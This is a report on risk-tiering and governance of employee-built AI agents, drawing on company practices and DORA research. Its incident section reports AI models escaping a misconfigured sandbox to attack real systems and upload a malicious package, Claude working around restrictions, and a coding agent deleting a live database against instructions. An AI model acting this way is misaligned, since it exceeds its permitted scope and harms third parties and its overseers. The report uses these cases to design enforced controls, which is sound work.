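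The retailer could copy this review process, but it shouldn't copy the tiers for its agents. The number of users is a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do, because even an agent with one user may be able to pay out large sums.

Block's data levels are a better guide to what the first agents should be allowed to read. Under the company's old rules, when engineers asked whether a type of data counted as personal information, the security team always answered that it depended. Block's *Data Safety Levels Framework* replaced those rules with four levels, inspired by those laboratories use for dangerous microbes. The level depends on the whole dataset, because a phone number is less sensitive alone than alongside a home address and a history of transactions. Tax returns are at level 4, which requires extra encryption and authorisation from more than one person.

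Product, security and compliance staff at Block developed the levels together. Detection at Scale, a podcast that interviewed Block's security chief, lists them as part of how the company introduced AI. The levels classify data rather than agents, so the retailer would still need separate limits on what its agents can do.

An agent may need a new owner as more people use it. The builder can own version A while five clerks try it. Once 50 clerks depend on it, the helpdesk manager is a better owner, because someone has to arrange cover when it fails. The single-order connector needs an owner on the platform team, since other departments' agents may use it too.

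### Dividing authority between the centre and departments

Microsoft underestimated how many people it would need. It began with five part-time administrators who met weekly and covered areas such as Teams and Power Platform. A slide about what the company had missed shows that the group has since added two full-time AI administrators, specialists in agents' identities, mailboxes and files, and specialists in agents that staff build on laptops.

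Microsoft is now working out how to divide the work among AI administrators, identity administrators, and the security and compliance teams. Garima Tiwari, a product manager there, told Redmond Channel Partner that it was harder to establish a weekly routine in which all the teams looked at the same information and made decisions together than to handle the technology, which she had expected to be the hardest part. A company should therefore budget for people's time as well as software.

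Departments also need some authority. At Microsoft, business units propose uses, IT manages settings and security teams watch for exposed data. Zapier has one executive responsible for spreading AI through the company and places small mixed teams inside its main departments. In its guidance for customers, Microsoft says central ownership makes governance more consistent but requires clear rules about who decides what.

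At the retailer, the central team should decide what an agent can access, and the department should decide what the agent does within those limits. Customer service can choose version A's tone, which complaints it handles and which clerks use it, because the department knows more about complaints than IT does. But the department shouldn't be able to let version A search every order, because a leak would harm customers and the whole company.

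Microsoft's IT department also consults teams before they build, partly to prevent duplicates. If two departments each build an agent for HR questions, employees won't know which answer to trust. The retailer should keep such consultations optional for low-risk agents, because a required consultation would be another gate that builders have to wait for.

Central teams can also run out of reviewers. At the parcel company Veho, more than 700 people who aren't engineers build internal applications with AI. The platform team is responsible for the guardrails and the review process, and says that how to review more code than any team could read is still an open question. If each of the 700 built one application a month and a review took an hour, Veho would need more than four full-time reviewers.

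### Who pays, and why builders use the platform

Microsoft sells Agent 365, the product behind its registry, for $15 per user per month, which would be $72,000 a year for a retailer with 400 employees. The models cost extra, and Info-Tech Research Group warns that as Microsoft moves towards charging by use, an agent working for hours could use far more than a chatbot. Under the $10 daily cap per clerk, version A could cost up to $11,000 a month if 50 clerks each work 22 days. Microsoft advises healthcare organisations to meter agents' use as they expand.

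A reasonable arrangement is for the central budget to pay for the platform, the approved connectors and the reviews, while departments pay for the models their agents use. If customer service had to pay $1,500 for a review, it would have a reason to describe its agent as low-risk. But if the centre paid for all model use, departments would have little reason to switch off agents they no longer needed. The retailer could also make the first month free, so that builders can try an idea without a budget.

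Convenience probably matters more to builders than price. Jones reports that adoption of Goose at Block grew faster as the company made it easier to start, by preinstalling it with connectors and models set up. Staff outside engineering had struggled to install connectors and didn't understand the keys they needed, so Block let them use their normal company sign-in instead. It also held weekly training sessions. Most employees said Goose saved them 50–75% of their time on common tasks. These self-reports are weak evidence of productivity, but they help explain why people kept using Goose.

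A paved road can be attractive even if it slows some of the work. InterWorks admits that AI could write the same basic applications much faster without its guardrails. In return, its platform handles hosting, sign-in and the web address, which builders would otherwise have to arrange themselves.

Some employees may avoid even a convenient platform because the company can see what they build there. Block later laid off 4,000 of its 10,000 employees, and AI with Alec's *The one word missing from Jack Dorsey's letter about Block's layoffs* points out that the chief executive's explanation never mentioned Goose. Goose's role in the layoffs is unclear, but a clerk who has automated half of their job and fears losing it has a good reason to keep quiet. The retailer could promise that for, say, a year it won't cut helpdesk jobs because of version A, but only if it intends to keep the promise.

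### What a small firm can do with bought tools

A small firm can buy most of what it needs for a low-risk tier. InterWorks rents hosting from Railway and uses Cloudflare to check each person's identity before they reach an application, so builders don't need to write their own login systems. A builder answers a few questions, such as whether the application needs a database. InterWorks' software then sets everything up and adds the application to the company's catalogue, which gives the firm an inventory without a separate form.

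A shop with 20 employees might not need custom software. It could buy one AI service with administrator controls, require the company sign-in, switch off all but two or three connectors and set a spending limit. According to Microsoft's guidance, manual tracking may be enough for a small organisation at first. If the shop tracks 20 agents in a spreadsheet, checking each one for five minutes a month would take less than two hours in total.

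Clinton advises companies to ask their existing suppliers to show them controls working. This is especially useful for a firm without security specialists. A shop owner, for example, could ask the supplier to demonstrate, in the shop's own account, that an administrator can remove an agent's "send" action and stop an agent that is already running.

The shop should probably do without a top tier. It is unlikely to have anyone who can test an agent like version C against determined attackers, and a person can approve its few large refunds. If it wants to automate small refunds, it should look for a payment provider that can enforce the cap.

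### A published scheme for banks

In March 2026, an industry project led by Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), produced an AI risk toolkit that is one of the more complete schemes for banks. Yeo (2026) reports in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* that the toolkit includes case studies from the bank DBS and others.

The toolkit's executive handbook lists 17 considerations, according to the law firm Linklaters. The first is to define who oversees AI, with the board and senior management accountable. Others include an inventory, an assessment of how much each use matters, controls proportionate to that assessment, and reviews before and after launch. This resembles the British and American approach to statistical models but covers AI directly.

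The handbooks are guidance on good practice. MAS had also proposed formal guidelines and was still reviewing consultation responses when Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* appeared.

A bank that lets many employees build agents needs a quick way to sort those agents by risk. Royal Bank of Canada wants to extend AI from several thousand specialists to all 96,000 employees, and lets branch managers and mortgage brokers build agents without writing code, according to Enterprise Aligned AI's *Royal Bank of Canada's AI Platform is Scaling Agentic AI*. If one employee in 20 built an agent, the bank would have 4,800 agents to assess.

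### What surveys show about adoption

Zapier (2026), which sells automation software and tools for governing it, surveyed 200 executives at large companies and published the results in April. Of these, 93% said governance constraints stop AI projects from reaching production at least occasionally. Executives could agree with this even if it had happened only once or twice at their company. The figure also includes projects that deserved to be stopped, so a retailer that refused to launch version C would count towards it.

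Evidence on agent inventories is weaker. AIplusInfo reports that only 18% of organisations have a complete and current list of their agents and that about a quarter use spreadsheets, but it does not describe its sample, and the origin of the 18% is unclear. Centric Consulting, which advises companies on governing agents, quotes a Gartner figure that 13% of organisations have "proper" agent governance. Without a definition of "proper", the figure does not show how many of those organisations use risk tiers.

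Shadow AI is harder still to survey, because it consists of tools that people haven't disclosed. In Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, 25% of practitioners said that AI systems reach production either because they work around governance constraints or for one other reason. So at most 25% reported workarounds, though some respondents may not have wanted to admit to them. A company will learn more from searching its own sign-in records than from any of these percentages.

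### Written rules and enforced limits

A company can announce its tiers in a day, but the limits take much longer to build. In the meantime, staff and executives may believe that a rule is protecting them when nothing enforces it. The four companies' accounts contain examples of both:

| Company | Rule that depends at least partly on people | Limit that software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Every agent must have two owners | New third-party apps stay off until IT enables them |
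| Anthropic | A person with the right authority must accept each risk | Connector credentials never enter Cowork's cloud sandbox |
| InterWorks | A personal application must stay on its builder's computer | Users must sign in before they reach an internal application |
| Block | Staff must not use Goose with certain sensitive data | Some connectors work only with approved models |

Block's rule about sensitive data may have some technical enforcement, but Jones doesn't explain how it works. In its guide to governing agents, Microsoft describes how a company could use data labels to require extra identity and device checks, but acknowledges that it hasn't introduced this policy itself.

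Only enforced limits should lower an agent's tier, so the retailer could record in its inventory whether each limit is enforced or only written down. Someone can check by trying to break each rule with a test account. If they can use that account to share version A with the whole company, the sharing limit is not enforced.

Microsoft has found that its professionally built agents tend to fall out of compliance when it introduces new policies, metrics or deadlines. Before the retailer extends the scheme or tightens a limit, it should list the agents that would break the new rule, tell their owners and set a deadline for fixing them. The platform can apply the limit automatically on that date, so the retailer doesn't have to rely on every owner to remember.

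## Judging whether the scheme works, and how it fails

Risk tiers should put stronger controls on the agents that could do serious harm and let harmless ones start sooner. There is little direct evidence that they do either. Liu and colleagues apply ARC to made-up profiles and don't compare its tiers with real incidents. The closest evidence on speed comes from clinical trials. Crosby and colleagues found that approvals were faster at sites that sorted applications by risk, but the trials didn't start any earlier.

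There is much more research on a related question, whether approval makes software changes safer. A lot of it comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google Cloud group that surveys technology workers about how they release software and what goes wrong afterwards.

### Outside approval of software changes

Almost 1,000 people answered the survey for DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019). DORA sorted their teams into four groups using four measures. The table compares typical answers from the best and worst groups.

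| Measure | Elite performers | Low performers |
|---|---|---|
| How often they release changes | Several times a day | Between once a month and once every six months |
| Time for a finished change to reach users | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Less than an hour | One week to one month |
| Share of changes that cause a failure | 0–15% | 46–60% |

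Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. Only 12% of all teams were low performers, so most organisations with formal approval were not. If half the respondents had worked under formal approval, for example, about 17% of that half would have been low performers, compared with 7% of the rest.

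Part of this result follows from the definitions, since two of the four measures are about release speed and waiting for a board slows a team down whatever the board decides. The finding about failures is more useful for risk tiers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval went with a lower share of failed changes, although its supporters expect it to stop bad changes. DORA did find support for the idea that approval could backfire, because extra approvals slow releases down, which leads teams to put more changes into each release, and large releases are riskier.

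One sentence in the 2019 report can be read as saying that earlier research linked heavy approval to fewer failures. The surrounding text contradicts this, and the 2018 book *Accelerate* reports no correlation between outside approval and the share of changes that fail (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

The review formula from earlier depends on d, the share of serious defects that a review catches. If formal approval leaves the failure rate unchanged, d is close to zero and the review takes time without preventing any losses. But a survey can't establish this, because failures may lead companies to add approvals. DORA observes that organisations often do so after a bad release. Companies with unreliable software would then have more approvals, and approval would look useless in a survey even if it helped.

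Team Topologies also quotes a study of financial firms whose change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed. At some firms, the board rejected nothing in 2019. The boards may not have been reading closely, or teams may have submitted only changes they had already tested well. Planted errors, like those for refund clerks, would show which explanation is right.

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change as the team writes it, with automated tests to catch faults early. It also found that respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) similarly describes change management as most effective at firms with more automation and less manual approval. Both companies sell automation software.

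None of this is an argument against tiers. In its guidance on change approval, DORA warns against treating all changes equally and advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. That is close to risk tiering, although DORA's surveys compared heavy with light approval and did not test tiers.

### Internal platforms and AI

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) provides more recent evidence on the paved road itself. It surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025, asking them to rate their company's internal platform on 12 characteristics, such as whether it helps them build secure applications and shows clearly when a task has failed. AI use had a strong positive relationship with the organisation's performance at companies with good platforms, but a negligible one at companies with poor platforms.

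This supports building a good platform before pushing staff to use more AI, but good platforms were also associated with slightly more failed changes and unplanned repairs. DORA suggests that teams take more risks when they can recover quickly and with little effort, and it considers the increase manageable given the better performance. AI use was also associated with more failures and repairs. DORA looked for evidence that faster development made those failures less damaging and found none.

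At companies with good platforms, people who used AI more also reported more friction in their work. DORA suggests that these platforms may be blocking inappropriate uses. If so, some complaints about a paved road are a sign that its guardrails work, so a company shouldn't judge the platform by its builders' satisfaction alone.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) uses the 2025 findings in a framework for estimating what AI tools are worth to a company. It expects performance to dip before it improves, partly because people need time to learn the tools and partly because there is more code to test and approve. DORA doesn't predict how deep or long the dip will be. The retailer should therefore record its approval times and incidents for a few months before it introduces tiers, and shouldn't abandon the scheme over one bad quarter.

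### Why these findings may not apply to agents

DORA's case for accepting more failures depends on those failures being easy to reverse. A software team can often undo a bad release by restoring the previous version, and DORA found that AI use helped team performance more where teams did this often. Refunds and emails are much harder to take back. Frequent small failures might be tolerable for version A, whose drafts a clerk can discard, but not for version C.

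A software reviewer can read the exact change that will go live, but someone who approves an agent can't read the replies it will write next month and can only examine its limits and a sample of its work. DORA's questions also weren't about attackers. Its failure rate covers changes that degrade a service, so a payment agent that a fraudster was quietly exploiting would count as a success.

DORA's 2019 respondents also differ from the clerks who might build agents. More than half of the respondents worked in software development or in running software systems, where colleagues can review their code. A clerk's colleagues may not know what a connector is, so peer review would need a trained reviewer from outside the team, which brings back some of the delay.

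Survey answers are also a poor substitute for records. DORA's 2025 report cites a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In that study, AI tools slowed developers by 19%, but the developers believed they were 20% more efficient. Builders might similarly misjudge how long an approval took or how often their agents fail.

Together, the surveys are reasonable evidence against sending every agent to a distant committee. They are much weaker evidence against reviewing the few agents that could do serious harm, because DORA did not study those reviews separately.

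### What a company should measure

Because there is so little outside evidence, a company has to collect its own. Five measures cover most of what it needs. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical company with 1,000 low-risk agents and 20 high-risk ones.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time by tier | Median working days from request to decision, and from request to first use | Middle tier: 9 days to a decision, 24 to first use |
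| Inventory coverage | Detected agents that are in the inventory, divided by all detected agents | 42 of 50, or 84% |
| Misclassification rate | Agents in the wrong tier, divided by agents checked in a random sample | 3 of 60, or 5% |
| Incidents by tier | Incidents per agent per year, and the largest single loss | Low-risk tier: 8 among 1,000 agents, largest loss $900 |
| Open exceptions | Exceptions in force, and how many have passed their end date | 12 open, 3 overdue |

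Each of these measures can mislead. Approval times look too good if the company counts only finished requests. If reviewers decide ten requests in three days each and leave another ten waiting for 60 days, the median for finished requests is still three days. The company should report the number and age of waiting requests alongside the median. DORA also suggests measuring what percentage of low-, medium- and high-risk changes need manual approval. For the low-risk tier of agents, that figure should be close to zero.

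Inventory coverage is meaningful only if the company also looks for agents outside its platform, for instance in sign-in records. If it counted only the platform's own agents, coverage would be nearly 100% however many agents ran elsewhere.

As well as counting its open exceptions, the company should add up the extra loss they allow, because one exception that lets an agent pay $4,000 matters more than ten that let agents read an extra folder of brochures.

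Incident rates are the hardest measure to interpret. If a company records incidents for 8 of its 1,000 low-risk agents and 2 of its 20 high-risk ones in a year, the rates are 0.8% and 10%. The company watches its high-risk agents more closely and notices more of their mistakes, so the tiers may seem to predict harm better than they do. Strong controls have the opposite effect. If they work, high-risk agents may have a lower incident rate than low-risk ones, even though the company put every agent in the right tier.

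The largest loss in the low-risk tier is a better test. If the company designed the tier so that no agent in it could lose more than $5,000, a single loss of $40,000 is enough to show that a limit failed or that the agent was in the wrong tier.

A company that introduces the scheme one department at a time could also choose the order at random, then compare departments that have the scheme with those still waiting. Within a few months, this could show whether harmless agents start sooner, but probably not whether the scheme prevents harm. If 1% of agents normally cause an incident each year and the scheme halves that rate, 500 agents would cause about five incidents a year without the scheme and two or three with it, a difference that chance alone often produces.

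### Auditing the tiers

An audit checks whether agents are in the right tier. The most valuable place to look is the low-risk tier, because nobody reviewed those agents before they started. The invented company could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 60 of the 1,000 low-risk agents at random.
2. Collect each agent's actual permissions, connectors and users, along with some of its recent work.
3. Have two people who know the tier rules, but did not build or approve the agents, assign each one a tier independently.
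4. Ask a third person to settle any disagreements.

Suppose 3 of the 60 should have been in a higher tier. The misclassification rate in the sample is 5%, but another sample would probably give a different figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. A sample of 60 would contain three or fewer misplaced agents only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 14%, and three or more about as rarely if it were 1%.

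Among 1,000 agents, that interval corresponds to about 10 to 140 in the wrong tier. A sample of 600 with the same 5% rate would narrow the interval to roughly 3% to 7%, but at half an hour per agent, reviewing the sample would take 300 hours instead of 30.

The company may be able to decide what to do without a narrower estimate. Suppose each misplaced agent has a 2% chance of a serious defect that would cost $150,000, as in earlier examples. The expected loss is $3,000 per misplaced agent, for a total of between $30,000 and $420,000. Checking all 1,000 agents would take 500 hours and cost $30,000 at $60 an hour. If the check found every misplaced agent and the company fixed them in time, it would roughly break even at the bottom of the interval and save money anywhere above it. The company could save most of those hours by having software compare every agent's permissions with its tier first.

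The assessors' consistency limits how much the audit can detect. If the two assessors disagree about 10% of the agents, a 5% misclassification rate may reflect unclear rules more than careless builders. The company should publish the disagreement rate with the audit result.

If the company wants to examine suspicious agents, such as 20 that are just under a limit, it needs to check them separately, because adding them to the random sample would inflate the rate. The audit also covers only registered agents. If the inventory contains 84% of the agents that the company detects, the missing 16% probably have worse controls than the rest, since nobody has given them a tier.

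### What to ask after an incident

A random sample often misses rare errors, so a company also has to learn from individual incidents. For each incident, reviewers should establish which tier the agent was in, which tier it belonged in, and which control would have stopped the harm. If the tier was wrong, the company may need to change its tier rules. If the tier was right, the company should repair or add that control rather than move similar agents to another tier.

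Anthropic's tests of its own models show that an experiment can be dangerous. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. But a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products.

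These tests appeared to have a very small blast radius because the targets were supposed to be simulated and the environment isolated. Someone who assigned a tier from that description could easily have put them in the lowest one. Under ARC, an agent that works without real-time supervision would be in Tier 3, but even a high tier would have helped only if it had led someone to test the network connection. A network that actually blocked outside traffic would have stopped the harm. Before each run, a short program could have tried to open an outside web page and cancelled the run if the page loaded.

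A company can't rely on the model to notice that a supposed simulation is real. Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make this clearer, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. In some of the original incidents, however, the models tried to stop the task. Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned but considers them unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reassuring for a refund agent, but the retailer should still test its sandbox. For example, before version C processes invented complaints, someone should send a $1 refund through the dummy payment system and confirm that nothing appears in the real accounts.

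Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check the company added afterwards. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

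In October 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The Next Web describes four cases that Anthropic found by scanning 481 million transcripts. Sampling would almost certainly have missed them. Even if ten of those transcripts had contained an attack on a real system, a random sample of one million would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of the ten. To find rare and serious failures, a company needs software that searches every log.

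In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his project's live database after he had told it to make no changes. In the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, the researcher Gene Kim also lists deleted production data among the problems he has seen or experienced with AI.

ARC would have identified the risk, because Liu and colleagues expect any coding assistant with access to production systems to be in Tier 3. But a high tier would not have protected the database if the main control was still an instruction to the agent. An agent without the credentials for a live database can't delete it, even if it ignores its instructions. Replit's chief executive responded by promising to automatically separate development databases from live ones.

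The evidence about Amazon is less clear. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that Amazon's retail website had suffered four severe incidents in a week, one of which prevented shoppers from checking out for six hours. An internal document linked a pattern of incidents to "GenAI-assisted changes", but someone later deleted the reference. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that Amazon publicly attributed an outage to "a software code deployment". These accounts depend on one newspaper's reading of internal documents, so it is uncertain how much AI contributed.

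According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which also relies on the Financial Times, junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Approval from a senior engineer on the same team is close to the peer review that DORA recommends. But the rule as described depends on who wrote the change and whether they used AI, rather than on what the change could break, which determines the possible harm. An AI-assisted correction to an internal help page would need a senior engineer's approval, while a handwritten change to the checkout might not. Senior engineers will also have less time for each change as AI produces more code.

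A tiered version would require senior approval for changes to checkout, prices and accounts, regardless of who or what wrote them. It could also release those changes to 1% of shoppers first, which would limit the harm if the reviewer missed something.

### Signs that the scheme is failing

Some failures are visible in the company's records before they cause a serious loss.

| Failure | Visible sign | First response |
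|---|---|---|
| Everything rated high | Deep reviews increase but rarely find anything, and more agents appear outside the inventory | Find the question that sends most agents to deep review |
| Everything rated low | Almost every new agent enters the bottom tier, often with the same template reason | Audit a random sample |
| Approval without reading | Reviewers reject almost nothing and decide within a minute or two | Submit requests with planted faults |
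| Limits that exist only on paper | A test account can do what the rules forbid | Classify the agents as if they had no limit |
| Many small risks adding up | No agent breaks a limit, but total spending or access keeps growing | Set a limit for the whole group |

A tier's size alone doesn't show whether its agents belong there. Almost every agent may be in the bottom tier because staff give false answers on the form, or because the company has so far built only drafting tools. ARC's top tier is crowded even for illustrative agents, but a payments company might have good reason to put half of its agents there. To tell whether agents are in the right tier, the company has to look at what reviews and audits find. If 40 deep reviews in a row lead to no changes, the agents may be harmless or the reviewers may be missing faults, so the company should plant a few faults to see whether reviewers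 catch them before it relaxes the rules.

The scheme can also fail when executives push to improve a single measure. If they reward reviewers for short approval times, the easiest way to earn the reward is to call more agents low-risk. If they reward a low number of incidents, staff may stop reporting them. Pairing measures makes them harder to game. For example, the retailer could count a fall in approval time as progress only if the next audit finds no more misplaced agents than the last one.

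The company could keep small risks from adding up by capping how many customer records all its agents together may open through each connector in a day. The platform team could first chart the daily total for a month to see what normal use looks like.

Incidents may also share a cause. All four of the Anthropic cases that The Next Web describes occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The retailer should therefore sort its incidents by connector, model and supplier as well as by tier. If three low-risk agents each make a mistake and all three use the same order-lookup connector, the platform team should examine the connector that day, even if the mistakes seem too small to investigate individually.
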